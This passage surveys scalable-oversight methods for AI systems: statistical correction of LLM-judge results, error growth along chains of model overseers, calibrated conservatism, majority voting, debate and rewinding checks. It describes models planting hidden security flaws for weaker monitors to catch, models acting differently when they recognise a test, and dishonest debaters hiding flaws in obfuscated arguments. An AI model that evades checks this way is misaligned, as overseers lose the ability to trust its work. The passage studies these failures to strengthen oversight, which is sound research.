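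Tieman and Markou offer a way to look for dissimilar models without ground truth. For each pair of models, they compressed the two models' ordinary written answers together to measure how much structure the answers shared. On other tasks, the pairs that shared least still failed together more often than chance would predict, but the excess was about half that of the pairs that shared most. Tieman and Markou did not test whether choosing such models makes a panel more accurate.

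Confirming that two checkers fail independently requires testing them on many known faults. If each misses 1 percent of faults and their errors are independent, both should miss only one fault in 10,000. Testers would need about 30,000 known faults, without a single joint miss, to be 95 percent confident that the joint miss rate was that low.

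## Checking later links against human labels, and what such checks miss

Suppose model A is wrong on 10 percent of software changes, and model B disagrees with A on 10 percent. B's error rate could then be anything from 0 to 20 percent, because its disagreements could correct A's mistakes or add new ones. Comparing B with A cannot narrow this range, but the engineers can narrow it by labelling some of the changes themselves and comparing B's labels with theirs.

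Re-anchoring checks a later link directly against human labels. It measures the combined effect of all the earlier links, so nobody has to estimate each link's error and assume that the errors are independent. But it uses up scarce human labels and works only where people can judge the models' work.

### Correcting a judge's total

A judge that approves or rejects work can make two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity is the share of good items that it approves, and its specificity is the share of bad items that it rejects. Since it approves most of the good items and some of the bad ones,

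observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for language models that judge other models' answers.

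Suppose the engineers want to know what share of model D's changes are safe. Model C judges 1,000 of them and approves 600. The engineers label another 200 and find 100 safe and 100 faulty. C approves 90 of the safe ones and rejects 70 of the faulty ones, so its sensitivity is 0.90 and its specificity is 0.70. The corrected rate is

(0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.30/0.60 = 0.50

So about 50 percent of D's changes are safe, although C approved 60 percent. With these error rates, C's approval rate is higher than the share of safe changes when that share is below 75 percent, and lower when it is above 75 percent.

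The uncertainty has three sources: the limited number of changes that C judged, and the limited numbers of faulty and safe changes that the engineers labelled. Let p be the observed rate, t the corrected rate, q₁ the sensitivity and q₀ the specificity. If C judged n changes, and the engineers labelled m₀ faulty and m₁ safe ones, then

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + t² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

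Here the variance is (0.000240 + 0.000525 + 0.000225)/0.36, or 0.00275. The standard uncertainty is its square root, 5.2 percentage points, which gives a 95 percent interval of about 40 to 60 percent. Lee and colleagues' adjustments for small samples change this only slightly, to 39 to 60 percent. In their simulations, such intervals contained the true rate close to 95 percent of the time, while intervals calculated from the raw approval rate almost never did.

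About three-quarters of the variance comes from the 200 human labels. Even if C judged a million more changes, the interval would narrow only from ±10 points to about ±9.

The correction applies to the total, not to individual judgements. One in four of the changes that C approved is faulty, and the formula doesn't show which ones. The company can therefore use it to work out how reliable D is overall, but not to determine whether a particular change is safe to install.

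### When it is better to ignore the judge

The engineers could have skipped C and used their own 200 labels as a random sample of D's work. If 100 of the 200 are safe, the estimate is again 50 percent, but the interval is ±6.9 points, which is narrower than the interval they got by correcting C's judgements.

Lee and colleagues found that if a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85 percent for the correction to do better, even in the most favourable case, where half the answers are correct. None of the seven models they tested as judges on Chatbot Arena comparisons was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. The much smaller GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

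Prediction-powered inference makes better use of a mediocre judge. It starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust for chance in which changes were labelled. Suppose C approves 60 percent of the 200 labelled changes and 64 percent of the other 1,000. The unlabelled changes are then probably a little safer, so the method raises the estimate from 50 percent to 52 percent, about half the 4-point difference. The interval shrinks to about ±5.7 points.

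Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, suggests using a judge in this way only if the squared correlation between its scores and people's is at least 0.4, and C's is only 0.375. Close agreement with people doesn't make raw scores safe to use either. In Arawjo's simulations, tests on raw judge scores too often reported a difference between groups that did not really differ. For many measures of agreement, the risk of this error was highest when the agreement was "almost perfect". This may be because even a small bias looks like a real difference when a judge has little random error.

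One advantage of the correction formula over the other two methods is that it remains valid when the share of safe changes differs between the labelled set and the new batch, provided that C's error rates stay the same. The company could then measure those rates once and correct its totals for many later batches, whereas the other methods need a fresh random sample each time.

### What the correction costs along a chain

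The denominator of the formula, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that approves good and bad items at the same rate. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, notes that the variance of the corrected rate grows as 1/J².

If each judge in a chain flips 10 percent of the previous one's labels at random, each judge multiplies J by 0.8. The table shows how many labels from the last judge give the same precision as one label from an engineer who is always right, assuming the company knows the last judge's error rates exactly.

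| Judges in the chain | J of the last judge | Labels needed if half the changes are faulty | Labels needed if 2 percent are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.6 | 8 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 2.4 | 19 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 3.8 | 37 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 9.3 | 107 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 87 | about 1,100 |

After five judges, the company needs about nine times as much data for the same precision. Rare faults require far more data, because the last judge's false alarms greatly outnumber the real faults.

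Model labels are cheap, but measuring the last judge's error rates requires human labels, and the formula also magnifies uncertainty in those rates. If engineers labelled 100 safe and 100 faulty changes, the interval could never be narrower than about ±5 points for the first judge and ±20 points for the fifth. The fifth judge would need about 15 times as many human labels to match the first.

### Error rates that change from one model to the next

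The main temptation in a chain is to measure a judge once and reuse the result for each new model it judges. Fiedler tested this reuse by having language models judge answers from two other models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to questions with known answers. The table shows Gemma's apparent lead in percentage points when Mistral Large was the judge.

| | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
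| Raw judge scores | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Prediction-powered, with separate labels for each model | −0.9 | +14.9 |

In biology, the shared correction reversed the true result, and its entire 95 percent interval, from −49 to −19 points, was on the wrong side of zero. Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so it could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Using separate labels for each model gave the correct sign but overstated the difference. In mathematics, the gap between the two J values could have been due to chance, but the shared correction still showed a clear difference between the models where there was almost none.

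The correction magnifies such errors because it divides by J. Suppose half of D's changes are faulty and C's specificity on them is 6 points lower than the engineers measured on earlier work. C's approval rate is then 3 percentage points higher than expected. The correction turns this into a 5-point error if J is 0.6, and a 9-point error if J is 0.33, as it is after five judges.

Fiedler recommends reporting J separately for each model that a judge evaluates. In an oversight chain, this requires new human labels at every link, because every link adds a model that no judge has evaluated before.

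The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* proposes estimating a judge's biases and the models' performance together. Its statistical model treats each score as the sum of effects from several factors, such as which model wrote the answer and whether a person or a language model graded it. This kind of analysis could show that a judge favours long answers or models from its own family.

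### Adding fresh data to the training

Correcting totals doesn't improve the next model in a label chain, because that model trains on the individual labels. Human labels can help it only if they are included in its training data.

The closest theory comes from research on generative models that train on each other's output. Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, studied models of the kind that generate images by gradually removing noise. If a share α of each generation's training data is fresh and the errors are small, an error from m generations ago counts only

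(1 − α)^(2m)

times as much as a new one. This is the same discount that Bakshi and Chakraborty derived for a simple word model. The table shows its effect, leaving out constant factors, along with what Khelifa and colleagues saw after 20 generations of a small test model.

| Fresh share | Weight of an error ten generations old | Total if every generation adds 1 unit | Test model after 20 generations |
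|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | settles at 5.3 | output widely dispersed |
| 50% | about a millionth | settles at 1.3 | some spreading, structure preserved |
| 90% | practically zero | settles at 1.01 | stable |

The third column extends the formula to a simple case. Khelifa and colleagues prove the narrower result that the gap between the model's output and the true data stays bounded if new errors shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite, and cannot disappear if new errors keep coming at a steady size.

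Without fresh data, nothing reduces the errors from earlier generations, so they add up. In *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Self-Consuming Generative Models*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) calculated that offsetting this requires the number of samples to grow as the fourth power of the number of generations. The tenth generation would need on the order of 10,000 times as many samples as the first. The researchers also found that adding model-generated data to a fixed amount of real data at first makes the next model worse, but past a certain amount makes it better.

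An accurate outside check can partly replace fresh data. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) studies a model that generates answers with random noise added and a verifier that accepts only those within a set distance of the truth. If that distance is small compared with the noise, the accepted answers cluster around the truth instead of the model's prediction, and repeatedly training on them shrinks the original error by a constant factor each round. If the distance is large, the original error cannot fall quickly. A smaller distance isn't always better, though, because it leaves fewer answers to train on.

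All of these results concern models that generate data or fit a line to it, not oversight, where the work gets harder with each link.

### Adjusting an overseer's caution

Human checks can also determine how cautious an overseer should be. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, propose a method in which a strong model suggests several actions, one of which is a safe default such as doing nothing. Weaker overseers score every action. The system then picks the action with the highest value of

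usefulness − λ × concern

where concern is the total difference between the overseers' scores for that action and for the default. The number λ sets the level of caution. After each action, the system learns whether it did harm and updates λ:

new λ = λ + η × (loss − α)

The loss is 1 if the action did harm and 0 otherwise, α is the harm rate the developer will accept, and η is the step size. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, a harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015, so 19 harmless actions cancel the increase from one harmful action. Once λ is high enough, the system always chooses the default and the harm stops. In the long run, therefore, at most 1 in 20 actions can be harmful.

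Overman and Bayati call this conformal calibration, after a family of statistical methods that give guarantees without assumptions about how the data arise. If λ starts at λ₀, and λ* is the level at which the system always chooses the default, then after T actions

harm rate ≤ α + ((λ* − λ₀)/η + 1)/T

With λ₀ = 0 and λ* = 3, the limit is 8.7 percent after 300 actions and 5.4 percent after 3,000. This limit holds even if an adversary chooses the situations.

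To test the method, Overman and Bayati had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write three patches for each of 300 real software problems. Half the time, they secretly told it to put a security flaw in the most thorough patch. Ten copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed the patches, and each saw only four other files from the project.

| Accepted harm rate | Patches chosen with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
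|---|---|---|
| Always the minimal patch | 0% | 12.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The harm rate stayed close to the target. With a target of 5 percent, however, the system solved only about half as many problems as it did without oversight, and its solve rate was only 2.3 percentage points higher than if it had always chosen the minimal patch.

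The guarantee holds even with poor overseers, as long as they score every non-default action at least slightly differently from the default. If they are bad at recognising danger, λ rises until the system rarely does anything useful, but the harm rate stays within the limit. The guarantee does depend on learning afterwards whether each action did harm. The researchers knew which actions were harmful because they had requested the flaws themselves. If a company's engineers noticed only half of the harmful changes, the rate of noticed harm would stay at 5 percent while the real rate was 10 percent.

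Overman and Bayati also say the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes. It becomes more conservative after a failure, which is too late if the first failure is irreversible.

### Work that people cannot judge

Every method so far needs someone who knows the right answer. Lee and colleagues state this assumption and treat human judgement as the truth. If the engineers make mistakes, re-anchoring measures how well C agrees with the engineers rather than how accurate C is.

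This can make C look better than it is. Suppose 100 of D's changes are faulty. The engineers miss 20 of them, and C misses the same 20 and 10 others. C's true specificity is 70 percent. But the engineers count only 80 changes as faulty, and C rejects 70 of those, so they measure its specificity as 87.5 percent. They also record the other 20 faulty changes as safe ones that C correctly approved.

People can often judge only some of the work. Suppose the engineers can judge 60 percent of D's changes and find that C is wrong on 5 percent of those. C's overall error rate is then between 3 percent, if it is never wrong on the rest, and 43 percent, if it is always wrong on them. If the engineers can judge only 10 percent of the changes, and C is still wrong on 5 percent of those, the range is 0.5 to 90.5 percent. Labelling more of the changes they can judge makes the 5 percent figure more precise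 but hardly narrows the range.

To get a single number, developers must assume something about the hard cases. The simplest assumption is that C does equally well on them, but a judge's performance can vary greatly even between subjects. In Fiedler's tests, Mistral Large had a J of 0.40 to 0.52 in mathematics and 0.09 to 0.38 in biology. The engineers could instead look for a trend. If C is wrong on 2 percent of small changes, 4 percent of medium ones and 8 percent of large ones, they might expect 16 percent on the next size up. But they can't use their labels to check whether the trend continues for changes too large for them to judge.

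### Qualities without an agreed definition

A judge and the engineers sometimes disagree without either making an error. Two engineers who fully understand a change may still disagree about whether it is "safe" because one counts a small privacy risk and the other does not.

Metrologists face the same difficulty when they count or classify things. Possolo and colleagues explain that a laboratory counting neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, needs a standard for what a neutrophil is. Because the cells vary, the standard may have to be a diverse collection of images with a description of the identifying features. The resulting count is traceable to that standard but not to the international system of units. Possolo and colleagues require a classification to have a reference that the relevant community recognises and accepts.

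The company could write such a reference for "safe", with worked examples of borderline changes. C's error rate would then have a definite meaning, but only relative to that document. People may not agree on examples for qualities such as honesty or good judgement in a research project. The problem gets worse at later links, where models produce kinds of work that the examples do not cover.

Another problem is that rating scales may be ordinal, which means that the order of the values has a meaning but the differences between them do not. Possolo and colleagues classify the strength of a hurricane on its five-category scale this way. If a judge's scores from 1 to 10 are ordinal, a one-point bias near the bottom may not be the same size as a one-point bias near the top, and subtracting the average bias from every score would not properly correct it.

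### Models that behave differently under test

Re-anchoring also assumes that the work people check is like the work they do not check. A model that can tell the two apart may break this assumption. Language models can sometimes recognise a test, and some have behaved better when they did. Researchers often cannot tell how much this recognition affects a particular result. For example, the failures that OpenAI's staff saw in internal use but not in evaluations could instead have arisen because long tasks create situations that the tests did not cover.

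Suppose D deliberately plants a flaw in 1 percent of its changes. If the engineers carefully check 300 changes at random, there is a 95 percent chance that at least one of them is flawed. If D recognises nine out of ten checks in advance and plants no flaws in those changes, the chance falls to 26 percent. If it recognises all of them, the measured rate is zero however many changes the engineers check.

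The engineers can make checks much harder for D to recognize by choosing which changes to check only after D has finished them. This is effective for routine work after release but not for tests before release, when the model has not yet had the access or responsibility it will have later. That difference may reveal the test.

### How physicists underestimated their own errors

Physicists have better standards than an AI developer and can repeat their experiments, but they too have often overlooked errors. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, Henrion and Fischhoff (2002, first published in 1986) give the example of Robert Millikan's 1912 measurement of the electron's charge. Fifteen years later it turned out to be off by 0.6 percent, or three times its standard uncertainty. Millikan had relied on a faulty value for the viscosity of air, so the error came from an earlier link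 in his chain of measurements.

Such cases were common. According to the blog Overcoming Bias's summary of the study, 7 percent of 306 estimates of particle properties fell outside their 98 percent intervals, compared with the 2 percent expected if the stated uncertainties had been right. In seven smaller sets of estimates, the share ranged from 7 to 57 percent, with a median of 14 percent.

Part of the explanation is how laboratories estimated their errors. Youden (1961) noted in *Systematic errors in physical constants* that laboratories often used a series of observations made under carefully controlled conditions. Such a series shows random scatter but not systematic error.

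Comparing laboratories can reveal some of what each has missed. In *Shades of Dark Uncertainty and Consensus Value for the Newtonian Constant*, Merkatas, Toman and colleagues (2019) examined 16 measurements of the strength of gravity. The results varied 4.2 times as much as their typical stated uncertainty. Metrologists call the unstated part "dark uncertainty" because it becomes visible only when they compare independent results. One team was later found to have applied the same correction twice, and another to have miscalculated two effects of a swinging weight's rotation. In 2018, a single laboratory used different methods to obtain the two results with the smallest uncertainties so far, and even these differed by 2.7 times their combined uncertainty.

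A common remedy is to multiply every stated uncertainty by the Birge ratio, a factor large enough to make the results consistent. To calculate it, analysts divide each result's distance from the weighted average by its stated uncertainty, square these numbers and add them up, divide the total by one less than the number of results, and take the square root. For the gravity measurements this gives √(198/15), or 3.6. Merkatas and colleagues object that this also increases the uncertainty of results that were probably accurate, and propose adding different amounts of dark uncertainty to different results.

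The software company could use the Birge ratio too. Suppose three teams audit model C and find error rates of 4, 6 and 9 percent, each with a standard uncertainty of 1 point. The average is 6.3 percent, with an uncertainty of 0.6 points by the usual formula. The Birge ratio is 2.5, which raises this uncertainty to about 1.5 points and suggests that the teams left some errors out of their uncertainty estimates.

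Past mistakes can also help set a margin before any disagreement appears. Shlyakhter (1994), in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, used records of old measurements and forecasts to estimate how often large errors occur, and fitted the errors with an exponential curve instead of a normal one. If the chance of an error larger than x standard uncertainties were e^(−x), errors larger than five standard uncertainties would occur about once in 150 cases, compared with less than once in a million under a normal distribution. A developer could build a similar record by comparing old estimates of each link's error with the errors people later found, though it would leave out any mistakes that nobody found.

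Agreement between auditors is weaker evidence than disagreement. Henrion and Fischhoff describe six measurements, all made before 1973, of a small asymmetry between matter and antimatter. The six results agreed reasonably well, but more accurate measurements since then have consistently differed from their average by about seven standard deviations. Nobody has found anything in how the experiments were done that explains the gap.

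## Links that reduce error by repeated or partial checking

Comparing a later link with human labels shows how much error has built up, but does not remove it. Engineers have long built reliable machines from unreliable parts by repeating work and taking a majority vote. An oversight chain can reduce error in the same way if its checkers make independent mistakes. For some tasks, an overseer can also check a small, random part of a stronger model's work and still be almost certain to catch a false result.

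### Voting at every step

In 1952 lectures published in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics*, John von Neumann asked how a machine could work reliably when its components sometimes fail. One of his examples, a memory cell that occasionally errs, loses its contents in the same way that a chain of random label flips loses the original label.

His remedy was to run three copies of a machine and take the majority answer. If each copy is wrong with probability e, and their errors are independent, the chance that exactly two are wrong is 3e²(1 − e) and the chance that all three are wrong is e³. The majority is therefore wrong with probability

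3e² − 2e³

For e = 0.10, this is 0.028. The component that counts the votes can fail too. If it reverses the result with probability v, the error becomes

v + (1 − 2v)(3e² − 2e³)

If each overseer in a label chain takes the majority of three independent labels from the previous link, then flips the result 1 percent of the time, an error rate of 10 percent falls to 3.7 percent after one link and 1.4 percent after two, and settles at 1.03 percent. Without voting, the same flips would raise the error rate from 10 percent to 17 percent after ten links and 45 percent after a hundred.

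To find where the error settles, set the formula equal to e. One solution is always e = ½, where the labels contain no information. Dividing that solution out leaves a quadratic equation, whose smaller root is

e = ½ × (1 − √((1 − 6v)/(1 − 2v)))

This gives an error below one half only if v is below 1/6. Otherwise, the error of every chain of three-way votes drifts towards 50 percent, however accurate the chain is at the start.

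| Voter's own error | Where the chain's error settles |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.03% |
| 5% | 5.9% |
| 10% | 14.6% |
| 15% | 31.1% |
| 1/6 or more | 50% |

The final error is never below the voter's own error, because nothing corrects the last vote. Larger votes tolerate a higher error rate in the voter. *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (Sun, 2025) derives a formula that gives a threshold of 23 percent for votes of five and 30 percent for votes of nine.

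The threshold of 1/6 applies to components that only vote. In a machine that does useful work, some components combine three different inputs, and an error in any one input can make the output wrong. Von Neumann's construction for such machines works only if each component fails less than 0.73 percent of the time, though he noted that extra rounds of voting could relax this limit. Links in an oversight chain also do new work, because each overseer judges harder material than the last. A threshold of 1/6 is therefore probably too high for them.

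Keeping the three votes independent requires a lot of duplication. If three overseers all read the same three labels, they inherit the same mistakes. Von Neumann proposed building separate copies of everything upstream, which triples the size of the machine with every added step. Ten steps would take about 59,000 times as many components, and he called the method impractical. He then proposed carrying each message on a large bundle of lines. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023) reports that, with this method, the number of extra components per original one has to grow only with the logarithm of the machine's size, a result that Dobrushin and Ortyukov later proved rigorously.

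Voting helps only on questions where each voter is right more often than not. If three models each have a 70 percent chance of missing a particular kind of fault, a majority vote misses it 78 percent of the time.

### How many checks each link needs

An overseer that can reject a claim after one failed check does not need a majority of checks to fail. If each check misses a false claim with probability s, k independent checks all miss it with probability sᵏ. For example, if ten independent checks each catch half of all false claims, about one false claim in a thousand gets past all ten.

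For a chain of n links to let a false claim through with probability at most δ, it is enough that n × sᵏ is no more than δ. Each link then needs

k ≥ log(n/δ) / log(1/s)

checks. With s = ½ and δ = 1 percent, that is 9 checks per link for a chain of 5 links, 13 for 50 links and 16 for 500. A chain a hundred times as long needs less than twice as many checks at each link.

The measurements of correlated errors suggest that checkers lose much of this protection when they share a blind spot. Choosing tests at random is another way to make checks independent. If a false claim would fail 30 percent of all possible tests, and an overseer picks a test at random each time, the probability that k tests all miss the claim is 0.7ᵏ. The same overseer can run all k tests if it runs each one correctly.

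### Splitting a task that is too large to judge

Iterated amplification relies on splitting hard questions into easier ones. The software company's engineers could have copies of A review ten parts of a large change, then combine the ten reviews and train B on the result.

Splitting a review into parts makes the overseers more capable but less reliable. If there are ten parts, each reviewed badly 1 percent of the time, and any bad review spoils the verdict, the verdict is wrong nearly 10 percent of the time. Repeating this at every link would soon make failure almost certain. Christiano therefore proposed a second step, reliability amplification, which uses redundancy to lower the failure rate before the next model is trained. Three copies of the model each propose an answer, then discuss the proposals and vote on which to approve.

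The failure rate depends heavily on where the company puts the votes. Let e be the chance that one copy's review of one part is bad, and assume that the votes work perfectly. If three teams each review all ten parts of the change and then vote on the whole, the failure rate is about 3 × (10e)², or 300e². If three copies vote on each part instead, it is about 10 × 3e², or 30e². Both arrangements use thirty reviews, but the failure rate is lower than e only when e is below about 0.33 percent in the first arrangement and 3.3 percent in the second.

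Redundancy is harder to use for open-ended work than for yes-or-no labels. If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, three sound copies of a model may all propose different answers, and a vote cannot identify the bad answer unless the copies can recognise good answers they did not propose. A bad copy that is more capable than the others could also persuade them to approve its proposal. In a long project, the copies must also agree on a shared plan, because choosing one copy's plan makes the rest of the work depend on that copy.

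Splitting a review can also introduce errors that redundancy doesn't remove. Two functions may each be safe alone but unsafe when run at the same time, and reviewers who each see only one cannot know this. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites a 2020 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their opinions on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

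### Debate

Debate uses a second strong model to find which part of an argument to check. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018. One debater gives an answer and splits the argument for it into parts. Its opponent disputes one part, the first debater splits that part again, and so on until they reach a claim small enough for the judge to check.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from code review. A reviewer says a function returns the wrong value for some input, and the code's author traces the function to defend it. The reviewer disputes one step, which calls a software library. The author cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the company runs a different version. The judge only needs to look up which version is installed.

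If each round halves the disputed part, an argument with a million steps takes about 20 rounds. The judge checks only the one step still in dispute at the end, so the judge's mistakes do not add up over the argument. However, a dishonest debater may be able to steer the dispute towards a step that the judge is likely to get wrong. The judge's error rate on the most misleading steps therefore matters more than its average error rate.

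In theory, a judge with little time can use debate to settle any problem that a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory (the class PSPACE), even if the computation would take extremely long. The guarantee still holds if some steps are human judgements that no formula describes, but the theory treats those judgements as correct by definition.

According to Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, debate also requires two equally capable models with the right incentives, one of which must argue for the truth. Training will produce a truthful debater only if lying is harder than refuting a lie, which may not hold for every subject. In the games Engels and colleagues ran, the best debate chain succeeded only about half the time across 400 arena points.

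An adversarial format may also be too hard for the weakest judges to follow. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a format in which two models work through their disagreement step by step. This format did 6.3 percent better than debate with the weakest judges but 3.7 and 2.8 percent worse with two stronger groups of judges. These figures come from one pair of models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

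### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

A dishonest debater can split an easy question into parts that are too hard for either side to answer. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose on its own in early debate experiments.

A quick test can show that a very large product of two primes is not prime, but there is no known efficient way to find its factors. A dishonest debater could claim that such a number is prime, divide all the smaller numbers into ten ranges, and say that no range contains a factor. The opponent knows that one of these ten claims is false but not which one. If it picks the wrong range, it loses the debate.

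*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) avoids the problem by making the debater write out the full argument in steps that a person could judge. An honest debater can then win without much more computation than its opponent. But this method loses the main advantage of recursive debate, that most of the argument never has to be written.

In prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues keep the recursion but change the opponent's role. The prover splits its claim into subclaims, and the estimator only states how likely each is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. The prover earns a reward proportional to the estimate's error, but only if it is right about the direction.

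In the example with ten ranges, the estimator can predict that exactly one subclaim is false and assign each a 90 percent probability of being true. These estimates already imply that the number is not prime. The prover cannot identify the range that contains a factor either, so it will probably pick a true subclaim, where the estimate is off by only 0.1. If it obfuscates again at the next level, the error shrinks to about 0.01, so the prover gains almost nothing from a flaw that it cannot locate.

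Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the estimator can hold a dishonest prover's average reward down with computation comparable to the prover's. Honest provers are guaranteed to win only if their arguments are stable. An argument has stability ρ if making each supporting answer wrong with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρ × ε. (The first version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. A July 2026 revision corrected it.)

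For example, if two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4. A claim that all 50 parts of a program are sound has a ρ of 50, because one bad part makes it false. With three levels of subclaims, the honest prover's guaranteed average reward is 1/ρ⁴, or 1/256 for the drug claim and about one in six million for the program claim, which leaves almost no reward to train on.

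An unstable argument loses even if it is correct, so the method gives up usefulness rather than safety. A programmer could make an argument more stable by supplying many overlapping tests, so that doubt about any one matters little. For the same class of problems, Li and Brown-Cohen (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, have since designed a protocol in which honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. They also prove that no protocol can do better on these problems if it can use human judgement only by asking for answers.

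### Checking one model by rewinding it

Debate is of little use if neither debater is trustworthy. Chen and colleagues showed that a weak checker can supervise a single untrusted model if the task is robust, meaning that changing a small share of the answers it relies on would not change its result. A false result then requires more than that share of the answers to be wrong, so a random sample will probably include a wrong one. Earlier work had proved that no such shortcut exists in general for fragile tasks, because a single wrong answer anywhere could change the result.

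A dishonest model could still invent each answer after hearing which one the checker wants. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, prevent this by saving the model's state after it finishes the work. The checker asks about one item, restores the saved state, and asks about another. Because the model has no memory of the earlier questions, it cannot adjust its answers to fit them. The checker accepts a false result in one run with probability at most 1/3, and in all R runs with probability at most 3⁻ᴿ, which is about one in 3.5 billion for 20 runs.

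To test the method, Guan and colleagues used a small image classifier that sees only six pixels of a handwritten digit at a time and identifies the digit correctly 59.4 percent of the time. The task was to find the classifier's majority answer over many of these six-pixel views. Whether there were 256 views or 67 million, the checker ran the classifier only about 76 times, and the chance of accepting a false result stayed below one in a trillion. With 67 million views, checking took an eighth as long as redoing the work, but the model being checked took about 60 times as long as the work alone would have taken.

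Guan and colleagues tested an easy case. They chose images with a clear majority, which they note a checker could have estimated by sampling views without the model's help. The protocol becomes necessary when later questions depend on earlier answers, and their experiment did not include such questions.

The guarantee also fails if the model can store notes somewhere that the checker does not rewind, as an AI agent with access to files or the internet could. Finally, the proof shows only that the model followed the procedure. If the procedure relies on engineers' judgements and the engineers consistently miss one kind of fault, the result can pass every check and still be wrong.

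### When the person checking makes mistakes

Most of these proofs assume that the checker carries out each check perfectly, but Zhang and colleagues allow for mistakes. In their main example, a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement the schedule must meet, then repeatedly picks one at random and asks the model for the records showing that the schedule meets it. The organiser ends the review if a check fails and accepts the claim after enough checks pass.

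Let q be the chance that a false claim passes a correctly executed check, and c the chance that the organiser executes a check correctly. The chance that a false claim passes is then at most

1 − c × (1 − q)

The organiser multiplies these limits together, one for each passed check, and accepts the claim once the product is at most δ, the risk they are willing to take. The probability of ever accepting a false claim is then at most δ, even if the model adapts its answers to everything that has happened so far.

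A true claim can also fail a check, and each extra check gives it another chance to fail. The table applies the formulas to a list of 20 requirements, with c = 0.98 and δ = 5 percent, assuming the model always answers adequately.

| If the claim is false | Checks needed | Guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| at least 1 of 20 requirements fails | 60 | 30% |
| at least 5 of 20 requirements fail | 11 | 80% |

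When a single conflict makes the claim false, 60 random checks are three times as many as it takes to go through the whole list once. Random checking saves work only when a false claim must fail many of the possible checks.

The theorem does not require the organiser's mistakes to be independent, but c must hold for every check, including the hardest. A systematic error, such as always misreading one kind of record, makes c zero for that check, and the guarantee no longer holds. The organiser can still follow up suspicions, as long as a fixed share of the checks remains random.

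Zhang and colleagues have not tested the method with people. In simulations, one language model checked another's answers to difficult exam questions. The answers that the checker accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

### Weak models as critics

A weak overseer may be able to help without judging anything. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a strong model answers a question, a weaker one comments on the answer, and the strong model revises its answer. The comment can point out a missing condition or incomplete reasoning without giving the solution.

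The table shows the percentage of problems solved. The last two columns count a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts was right.

| Task | One attempt, no critic | One attempt, weak critic | Any of 16, no critic | Any of 16, weak critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 50.5 | 52.0 | 83.8 | 90.4 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 61.6 | 72.1 | 77.8 | 90.8 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 71.7 | 75.0 | 86.7 | 90.0 |

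In mathematics, the critic could solve only 40 percent of the problems itself, but the stronger model still made a small gain with the critic's comments, solving two more problems out of 60. The figures for 16 attempts are less relevant to oversight, because someone would have to know which of the 16 answers was right.

Some of the improvement may come from having a second try. The experiments did not test whether the strong model improved when it revised its answer without comments. When Jin and colleagues deliberately reused comments that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, the model still solved 88.0 percent of the instruction tasks within 16 attempts, compared with 77.8 percent with no comments and no revision. On the science questions, such comments removed the whole gain.

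They also trained strong models to answer as they would have after a useful comment. Average accuracy rose from 61.6 to at most 68.7 percent on instructions and from 38.2 to at most 42.7 percent on 121 science questions. The gain on science questions had mostly disappeared by the end of training, when accuracy was 39.3 percent. The method counted a comment as useful only if it led to a correct revised answer, so it still needed ground truth. In the software company, C could suggest improvements to D's largest changes, but somebody would still have to determine whether the revised changes were safe.

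### Which tasks allow these checks

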